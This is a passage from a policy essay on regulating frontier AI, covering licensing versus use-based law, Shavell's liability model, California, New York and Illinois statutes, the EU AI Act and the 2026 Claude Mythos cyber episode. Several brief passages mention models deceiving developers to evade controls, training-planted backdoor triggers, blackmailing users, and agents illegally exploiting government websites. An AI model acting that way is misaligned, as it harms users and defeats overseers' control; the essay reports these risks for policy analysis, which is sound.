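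Their other example was Falcon, then one of the best language models that anyone could download. They estimated that training it on 384 chips for 60 days could cost less than $1 million. At the rental prices they list, it would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Many organisations could afford even the higher figure.

They conclude that licensing would delay the danger by a few years at most. Whether that is a decisive objection depends on whether laboratories and software companies use the time to fix their weaknesses. If they do, even a short delay could prevent a lot of harm.

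Kapoor and Narayanan also think that licensing would make other risks worse by leaving only a handful of companies at the frontier. When thousands of products run on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them. If many employers screen applicants with that model, a person it ranks badly may be rejected by all of them. The few remaining developers would have more say over what people may discuss with a chatbot, and perhaps over what they believe. They would also have more influence over their own regulator. All of these risks come from having few suppliers, which high training costs can also cause.

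### Hammers and explosives

Matt Perault of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, took up the argument when American state legislatures convened in 2025. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't regulate how companies make hammers. Legislators likewise put no duties on the technical protocols behind email and websites, but held people responsible for what they did online.

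Perault thinks existing law already covers most harmful conduct, including fraud, unfair trade practices and civil rights violations, whether or not the wrongdoer used AI. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need to share more information. But rules for developers would mostly burden start-ups, which, unlike large companies, cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance. Howard argued similarly in 2024 that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them (quoted in Willison 2024).

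a16z has a financial interest in lighter rules for start-ups, but that doesn't make the comparison wrong. Its weakness is that it works only for tools that do limited damage. A person with a hammer can hurt a few people before someone intervenes. The law treats explosives differently. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, gives them as the standard example of an activity so dangerous that whoever engages in it must pay for any accident, however careful they were. A model that writes emails is like a hammer. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is closer to an explosive, and one model may be able to do both.

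### One model in three uses

Use-based rules are usually stricter for more dangerous uses. John deVadoss proposed tiered rules of this kind in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026. The following example uses an invented statute with three tiers.

Suppose a company sells three customers access to the same model. A café owner wants help writing a menu, a large employer wants to rank job applicants, and a water utility wants the model to adjust its pumps.

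| Customer | Duty before use | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Café owner | None | Ordinary consumer law applies, for example if the menu omits an allergen |
| Employer | Assess the system for errors and bias, and have a person review rejections | A rejected applicant can complain to a regulator or sue for discrimination |
| Water utility | Tell the regulator, and pass a safety audit before connecting the model | The regulator can fine the utility and order it to disconnect the model |

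The model is the same in all three cases, and its developer has no duty in any of them. That makes sense for the pumps, because the utility's engineers know what a wrong command would do and the developer does not. It works less well for the employer. A manager who used the model to write a staff canteen menu can paste 50 CVs into the same chat ten minutes later, and the statute then depends on the manager noticing that the duties have changed.

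A fourth customer, who wants to poison the water supply, will not submit to an audit. Criminal law applies to that person, but the utility's own defences are more likely to stop the attack. Those defences also work whichever model the attacker uses, including a stolen or foreign one. Howard's proposal to secure infrastructure therefore does more to prevent disasters than the rest of his programme.

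Rules on use can also require permission. If the regulator has to approve the audit before the utility may connect the model, the utility is under a permission regime, though the developer isn't. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends governing AI the way governments govern driving and the practice of medicine, both of which require a licence.

### Paying afterwards or taking care beforehand

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make people careful and when the government should set safety standards in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, identified four factors:

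- whether the people running the risk understand it better than the government does;
- whether they could pay for all the harm they might cause;
- whether anyone would sue them;
- how much each system costs to administer.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three into mathematics. Suppose a company spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident is P(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the company to choose the x that makes this total as small as possible:

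x + P(x) × h

A company that fears only a lawsuit looks at a different total. If it has assets of A, it can't pay more than A, and there is only some probability s that anyone will sue. It therefore minimises:

x + P(x) × s × min(h, A)

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two totals are the same and the company takes exactly the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

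A government standard doesn't depend on lawsuits or on a company's assets. But the regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. As a result, relatively safe companies spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones spend too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could do $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. The best single standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have $80,000 and face a 90 per cent chance of being sued, but worse if they have $60,000 and face a 50 per cent chance. In the second case, his figures imply that under liability alone the most dangerous company would spend about $80 when it ought to spend about $92, which more than triples the chance of an accident.

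The best policy often combines a standard with liability. In the case with a 90 per cent chance of suit, Shavell would lower the standard to $70 and let the fear of lawsuits push the more dangerous companies above it. Companies that meet the standard can still be sued. Liability adds nothing only when the threat of lawsuits is very weak.

In this model, "regulation" means a standard that a company must meet before it can operate. The model doesn't address whether an official must first confirm that the company meets it. So a finding that lawsuits are too weak is a reason to impose duties before harm occurs, but a published rule with inspections might work as well as a licence would.

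### Fraud and a mass-casualty attack

Shavell wrote about accidents rather than deliberate harm, but his factors still apply to criminals who weigh the likely punishment, and to developers, banks and laboratories that could take precautions against crime. The table compares a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice with a group that uses AI to make a biological weapon.

| Factor | AI-assisted fraud | AI-assisted mass-casualty attack |
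|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Banks and victims see how the fraud works; the developer rarely knows what a call is for | The developer knows the model, and government scientists may know more about the pathogen |
| Can the wrongdoer pay? | Sometimes, and prison can add to the penalty | No, and most developers couldn't pay either |
| Is a suit or prosecution likely? | Fairly, if investigators can trace the money | Perhaps, but it may not matter to the attackers |
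| Administrative cost | Arises only after a fraud, but there are many small cases | Advance checks cost money every time, but on few developers |

An invented example shows how much the second and third factors matter. A fraudster steals $20,000, owns $50,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of being sued successfully. The expected payment is $6,000, so the fraud is profitable. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to make up for the wrongdoers who escape, here by dividing $20,000 by 0.3 to get about $67,000. But the fraudster has only $50,000, so the expected payment rises to just $15,000, still less than the amount stolen. The threat of prison has to provide the remaining deterrence, and for ordinary fraud it often can.

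Suppose an attack does $100 billion of harm, and the law also makes the developer liable. If the developer has $10 billion and a 50 per cent chance of losing in court, it expects to pay $5 billion, or 5 per cent of the harm. A start-up with $100 million and the same odds would expect to pay 0.05 per cent. A richer developer has more to lose, so liability restrains it better. On this factor alone, an advance rule is needed more for a small developer of a dangerous model than for a large one, although most proposals exempt small developers.

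Money also can't make up for some of this harm, such as deaths in an epidemic, even if the developer is rich enough to pay. Shavell in any case considers compensation a poor reason for having a liability system, because insurance can compensate victims more cheaply. He cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more to administer for each dollar that victims receive. Liability is mainly meant to make people careful beforehand, and it can't deter attackers who want people to die and don't expect to survive themselves.

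Victims also won't sue a developer if they never learn that its AI system was involved. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, possibly in part because the scope of the legal duty was unclear.

Information is the factor that most favours use-based law, but less so for the worst risks. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that the regulator understands and companies don't. If companies underestimate the danger, the regulator's standard can correct their mistake. A government with secret intelligence about biological weapons may be in that position. But it may also know very little about a new model's abilities until it tests the model, and if companies don't know either, neither side has an information advantage.

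Punishment after the event is therefore suitable for fraud, but a mass-casualty attack calls for preventive measures. These could be a duty on the developer, better defences at laboratories, or both.

### Dangers that form in training

Howard argues against regulating development partly on the grounds that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a model can acquire dangerous tendencies in training, such as deceiving people or pursuing aims its developer never intended. Someone could also plant text in the training data that makes the model malfunction when it later encounters a particular phrase. The harm appears during use, but its cause arises in training, and an ordinary user has little chance of finding it.

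A law that regulates the user's conduct does not help if the model tries to blackmail or defraud the user.

Rules on use also require legislators to guess what people will do with the technology. Jeremie Harris told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT. He said that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks. The Fortune commentary uses the same point to argue against testing before release, since nobody can test a tool that hasn't been invented yet. It recommends continuous checks once the model is in use.

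AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to say who did wrong. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects some agents to work for many people at once, and some to act on instructions so vague that nobody can be said to have ordered what they did. A law that punishes harmful use can only be applied to a user who chose to do something harmful, or at least failed to take reasonable care.

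In October 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its agents had acted illegally by exploiting flaws in government websites. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw the opposite conclusion from Leicht's. They have spent several years building DBOT, a system of agents that values companies, and they think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology. They would therefore combine legislation on uses and consequences with monitoring by companies. These guardrails can limit the damage if an organisation restricts what its own agents may access, but they do less against agents that belong to someone else, which is what the government websites faced.

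Leicht raises two further difficulties. The first is that some harms build up across many products. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no review of a single phone or app would have revealed it. But a review of a single AI model would probably miss such an effect too, so this is also an argument against requiring approval for models.

The second is that rules for products don't cover models that a developer keeps for itself. Use-based law can fill part of this gap. A company that uses its own model to trade on financial markets is a user, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, so a law on trading could apply. But that law wouldn't require the company to protect the model from theft or to check what it had learned in training.

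### A job advertisement in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating uses can be more burdensome than regulating models, because far more people use AI than develop it, though supporters often present use-based law as the lighter option. An earlier Hyperdimensional essay made the same point, that regulating only "use" or "risk" sounds market-friendly but often covers much more activity.

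Their main example is House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature seriously considered until mid-March 2025. The bill aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment" for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to, or terms for, things like jobs, loans, insurance or health care.

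That might be reasonable for a bank that lets software decide on loans. The problem was that the definition of a decision included smaller choices made on the way to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. The business might therefore have to assess the algorithm and write a plan for managing its risks. It might have to do the same if it used a chatbot to help write the job description.

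The example works better with a larger employer. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account, the bill would not have covered many small businesses, because it exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. They also acknowledge that a judge might have rejected such a reading as absurd, but a company deciding whether to use a chatbot can't wait for a ruling and may decide that the chatbot isn't worth the trouble. The bill never took effect in that form, so nobody has measured its costs.

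If every use needs paperwork, senior managers will tend to decide how the whole company uses AI, and an employee who could have tried something useful in an afternoon may never ask for permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that general-purpose technologies bring most of their economic benefit through widespread experiment.

The Texas bill was not unusual. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, found that rules for AI in "consequential decisions" were the most common approach among state legislators. Ball and Ramakrishnan found the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. They do not reject all rules on use, but they would not turn to them first.

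### How defenders of use-based law answer

Some defenders of regulating uses reject bills like the one in Texas. FREOPP, a free-market think tank, says legislators should first have to explain why existing law fails to cover the conduct that worries them, and that any new rule should be narrow. Its preferred example is the federal Take It Down Act. The act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, once someone flags them, and it places no requirements on employers who post jobs.

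Narrow rules are hard to write, however, even when the drafters have a specific harm in mind. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* describes a California measure meant to stop companies from using AI to fix prices. According to an expert it quotes, the definition was so broad that the state could "accidentally regulate effectively all market transactions". The example shows why R Street favours patience and existing policies.

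State legislators seem to have become more cautious. *The State of State AI* (Rice, 2025) reports that in 2025 they moved away from sweeping frameworks towards narrower bills, often about transparency. Some of those bills covered sensitive uses and others particular technologies. This suggests that use-based laws can go wrong as the Texas bill did, but don't have to.

*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, surveyed state AI bills and found that about three-quarters dealt with uses, not with how developers design or train models. The survey was mainly meant to show that Congress could set national rules for models and leave most state laws standing, but it also shows that use-based regulation is already normal in the states. However, counting bills doesn't measure how much they would burden businesses. A bill on fake intimate images counts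 the same as one on every "consequential decision", though the second might affect a thousand times as many businesses.

Another answer is to address both uses and models. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't be expected to do it alone. This position is easier to defend than Howard's, and it fits Shavell's finding that standards and liability often work best together. But accepting it means giving up the claim that governments can leave model development alone.

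The line between laws on uses and laws on models is not always firm. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a fraud statute that lets victims recover their whole loss from the developer of the model that the fraudster used. It looks like a rule about conduct, but it would force developers to change how they build their models. Legislators have a good reason to write such a statute, because the fraudster often can't pay. Shavell lists as a standard remedy that when wrongdoers have no money, the law can instead make someone with some control over them liable. For AI that is usually the developer, whom Howard and Perault wanted to leave out.

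## 2024–2025: published duties in place of approval

Legislators can make developers responsible for their models' dangers without making them wait for approval. California's legislature tried this in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, but three states, including California, have since reused its main threshold.

### What SB 1047 would have done

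The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the cost test because computation gets cheaper, so a threshold of 10^26 alone would in time have caught far more than frontier models. With both tests, the real threshold rises as prices fall. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied.

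Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

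The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of it. Developers judged the risk themselves, without needing an official's agreement, and had 30 days after release to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance.

The Attorney General could sue a developer they thought had broken the law and ask a court to stop the release. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation (for example, $10 million if the computation cost $100 million), and 30 per cent for later violations. A court deciding whether a developer had been careful enough could compare its safety plan with those of its competitors, which would have helped a careless company if the whole industry was careless.

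The final version of SB 1047 replaced the Frontier Model Division, the office that Ball feared would outgrow its remit, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have had power to approve regulations on thresholds and audits, but not to approve models. The bill therefore set rules rather than requiring a licence, though a court could have enforced them by blocking a release.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If they are, that is a stronger reason to cover more models than to cover none. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which is an argument for regulating uses. But he agreed with the bill's author that California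 could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### o1 and the trouble with counting operations

OpenAI had illustrated Newsom's point on 12 September 2024, 17 days before the veto, when it released a preview of a model called o1 and a much smaller one called o1-mini. (Ball and Ramakrishnan place the release shortly after the veto.) OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train o1 to work through a problem before replying. Many people had instead expected the next frontier model to be a huge one that took far more computation to train than GPT-4.

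o1 did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming, and it did better still when it had longer to think. An operator could therefore get more out of the same model by spending more on computation each time someone used it. None of that spending counts towards a threshold based on training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan report that people disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but think it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. An operator can also split a task among hundreds of small models working at once, each below the threshold.

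Training computation has also become harder to measure. The stages after a model's main training run used to take about 1 per cent of the total, but by 2025 observers put their share at 10 to 20 per cent. Developers also use existing models to generate training data, and runs often fail and have to restart. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its final run, 1.5 × 10^25 on a failed attempt, and 1 × 10^25 on generating data. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold, but the final run alone is 20 per cent below it, so the developer has an obvious reason to count only that run.

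A threshold still has some use despite these problems, because the best models will probably exceed any fixed number within a few years. By then, however, many ordinary models will exceed it too. Legislators also can't easily replace the threshold with a list of dangerous skills. If a law applies only to models with a known dangerous skill, a developer can avoid it by not testing for that skill.

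### Regulating the company by what it spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on spending instead. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on computation.

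They compare AI companies to banks. A drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can examine the drug itself. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so the law regulates the bank. An AI service is like a bank's products because the company keeps changing it. A model whose weights are public is more like a drug, since its developer can no longer change the copies people have downloaded.

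Entity-based regulation avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one has to define how big a change counts as a new model. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models. The law could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a foreign government that steals a valuable training method.

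The trigger exempts small firms because few can spend close to $1 billion. A start-up with a research budget of $50 million would be at a twentieth of the threshold and could tell without legal advice that it was exempt. This answers much of Perault's complaint about the burden on start-ups and leaves the regulator with only a handful of companies to watch.

A large company might try to escape the duties by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that this would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

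Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous. If training costs fall as fast as the forecast in *Certified Safe* implies, a company could train hundreds of such models by 2028 without reaching the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. The gap below the trigger matters more because, as Shavell's model implies, lawsuits restrain small developers least.

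A spending trigger also determines only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan list duties that could go with it, from publishing test results to obtaining site licences and undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear power plants must. If it included the licences and inspections, their proposal would be a permission regime.

### Three state laws

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report appeared in June 2025. California then enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. California State Assembly staff described the new bill as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

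SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised. It dropped the cost test and reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Unlike a spending test, the revenue test exempts a company with rich investors and no customers from these duties, even if it spends billions on training. Such a company would only have to publish a basic report, listing such things as the model's languages and intended uses.

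SB 53 also left out SB 1047's duty of care and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. These omissions mattered more than any change to the threshold. Instead of the ban, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it decides whether to release a model, and to follow what it published. Neither bill required approval before release.

Legislators also narrowed what developers must report afterwards. SB 1047 required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a stolen model until someone is hurt. The text requires no injury for one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this,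 and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law, with the same definition of an incident but a shorter deadline for reporting one. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

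The filing requirement differs from a licence because the statute doesn't let officials reject a statement on the grounds that they think a model is dangerous. The statement only has to give facts such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of what it owes towards the office's costs. The requirement would become a licence only if officials refused to accept a complete statement, or kept asking for more until the company gave up on its release date.

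Illinois passed a third version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, show it unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the findings. SB 1047 would have required a similar audit from 2026, but its auditor would have checked compliance with the duty of care. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act and its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

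At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by "building safeguards" rather than banning them, Capitol News Illinois reported. Air travel is an odd precedent for this law, because a manufacturer needs official approval of a new airliner's design.

The table shows the main duties of a large developer under the three state laws and the EU's AI Act.

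| Law | Before or at release | Afterwards | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model's risks | Report critical incidents within 15 days | The statute gives no one this power; penalties reach $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | No such power; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
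| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a report on the model and file a disclosure statement; publish a framework from 2028 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; annual audit from 2028 | No such power; same penalties as New York |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these models since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Yes, the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

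All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the states' laws do not clearly limit the penalty for each day, so a company that breaks several duties at once might pay several times the amounts in the table. The same article finds most of these duties in a draft federal bill.

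### Is the EU's system a permission regime?

The EU's duties are broader than the American ones. As Schuett and colleagues summarise, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, so it could cover a small but capable model like o1-mini.

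These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) adds that "in serious cases" the office may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

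In law this is still not a permission regime, because a provider can release its model without the Commission's approval. The Commission can order a model off the market afterwards, just as a food regulator can order the removal of a product it did not approve in advance.

Practice could differ from the law. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice", and will use its formal powers if those fail. A company discussing a model with officials who could fine it €600 million may delay the European release until the officials seem satisfied. If companies did this routinely, the result would be de facto licensing, even if no official ever asked for a delay.

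Formal commitments could also make a company need permission to release a model. Under *Article 93, EU AI Act* (2024), a provider may offer to take measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission may make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies accept conditions to end an investigation. If a company under pressure promised not to release its next model in Europe until the AI Office had approved its safeguards, and the Commission made that promise binding, the company would need permission that its competitors did not. Article 93 does not clearly rule this out.

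### Leaving the decision with the developer

The main objection to published duties is that the company still decides whether its model is safe enough to release, even though it will profit from the release. In the American states, the company also chooses the tests, interprets the results and, through its framework, partly sets its own standard.

The penalties do little to change this. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million roughly every 53 minutes. If its tests give an ambiguous result the week before a competitor's launch, a $1 million fine is unlikely to decide whether it releases the model. Damage to its reputation, lawsuits from victims and the consciences of its staff may matter more, but these pressures existed before the statutes.

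Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, but they still favour starting with broad duties. They assume the risks are poorly understood, regulators have limited expertise, and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. Officials can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules for it. Schuett and colleagues would therefore require developers to follow general safety principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how they do so, and make the rules more specific as knowledge improves.

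An agency that has to approve models would lack the same knowledge, and might refuse models based on guesses. Published reports also allow scrutiny by people whom a confidential application would leave out. Researchers can question a company's tests, and an employee who knows that the results were worse than reported can go to the Attorney General. California and Illinois protect safety staff who do so if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

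This reply works better for the EU than for the American states. The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office can inspect a model to check whether they have. The state laws set no level of safety that a model must reach, and the state offices that receive the reports have no power to test models. SB 1047 would have set such a standard, and the Illinois audit requirement will add some outside scrutiny from 2028. Until then, government testing of American models before release depends largely on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

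## April to June 2026: the US order on voluntary pre-release review

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale. The company had found that Mythos was very good at breaking into computers, so it chose a few dozen organisations to use it first. Within a month, White House officials were discussing whether the government should have a part in such decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that invites, but does not require, developers to show the government their most capable models early.

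### What Mythos could do

To break into a computer, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain control. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared it with Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker had already fixed. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

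Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that abilities might appear without anyone planning them. Using it took little expertise or money. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone remotely crash a machine running the system, along with several dozen other findings.

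The British government's tests of Mythos Preview probably understate what a rich attacker could do with it. The AI Security Institute capped the computation the model could use in each attempt, and its results were still improving at the cap. In May, a newer version of the model solved the testers' second simulation, which represents an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

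Anthropic limited the release of Mythos largely because the model could combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). The company wanted software makers to repair their products before attackers got a similar model. But repairs are slow, and by the time of the announcement, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details.

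### Two companies choose their users

Anthropic's scheme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners. They were four big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three makers of chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use in total and promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned.

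A week later OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that companies should instead check people's identities against clear, objective criteria.

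Anthropic kept the whole model from everyone outside its list, whereas OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public but had it refuse many requests connected with hacking, and relaxed the refusals for people it had checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses unless the user is a verified defender, in which case it writes the exploit so that the defender can test a repair, but it will not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer people may use, also writes the program for attacking the live site. It is meant to refuse less often than the ordinary model, not to be much more skilled.

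| | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber, by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Individuals and organisations that applied and passed OpenAI's checks |
| What they got | Mythos Preview itself | Fewer refusals; for some, GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Permitted work | Finding and fixing weaknesses in important software | Security work on systems the user owns or has authority to test |
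| Other conditions | After the free use, $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written | Internal use only, no resale; stronger account security for the most permissive models |
| Everyone else | No access | GPT-5.5 with its ordinary refusals |

OpenAI still has discretion over whom it approves. Under its terms, it weighs, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure objectively. A commercial contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. But anyone could apply, while most organisations had no obvious way into Glasswing apart from a route for maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it opened a scheme with three levels of access, for which security teams could apply.

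Neither company could control what its competitors released. GPT-5.5 went on sale about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos's capabilities. From then on, the public's access to roughly that level of skill depended on how well OpenAI's refusals worked. A company that holds back a dangerous model gives defenders a head start, but a competitor can end that head start at any time by releasing a similar model. This gives governments a reason to take an interest even if every company behaves responsibly.

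### The plan of early May and the cancelled signing

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering compulsory government oversight of models before release. Under the plan, an executive order would create a group of executives and officials to design the process, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Some officials wanted a weaker system that would let the government see new models first but not block them. The next day the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

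On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, made the plan sound like a licensing scheme when he said that models that might create vulnerabilities should be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then appeared to soften this by saying the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The review was voluntary by the time officials had a draft ready to sign. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported on 20 May that the draft also left open what the government would do if it found a model dangerous.

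President Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

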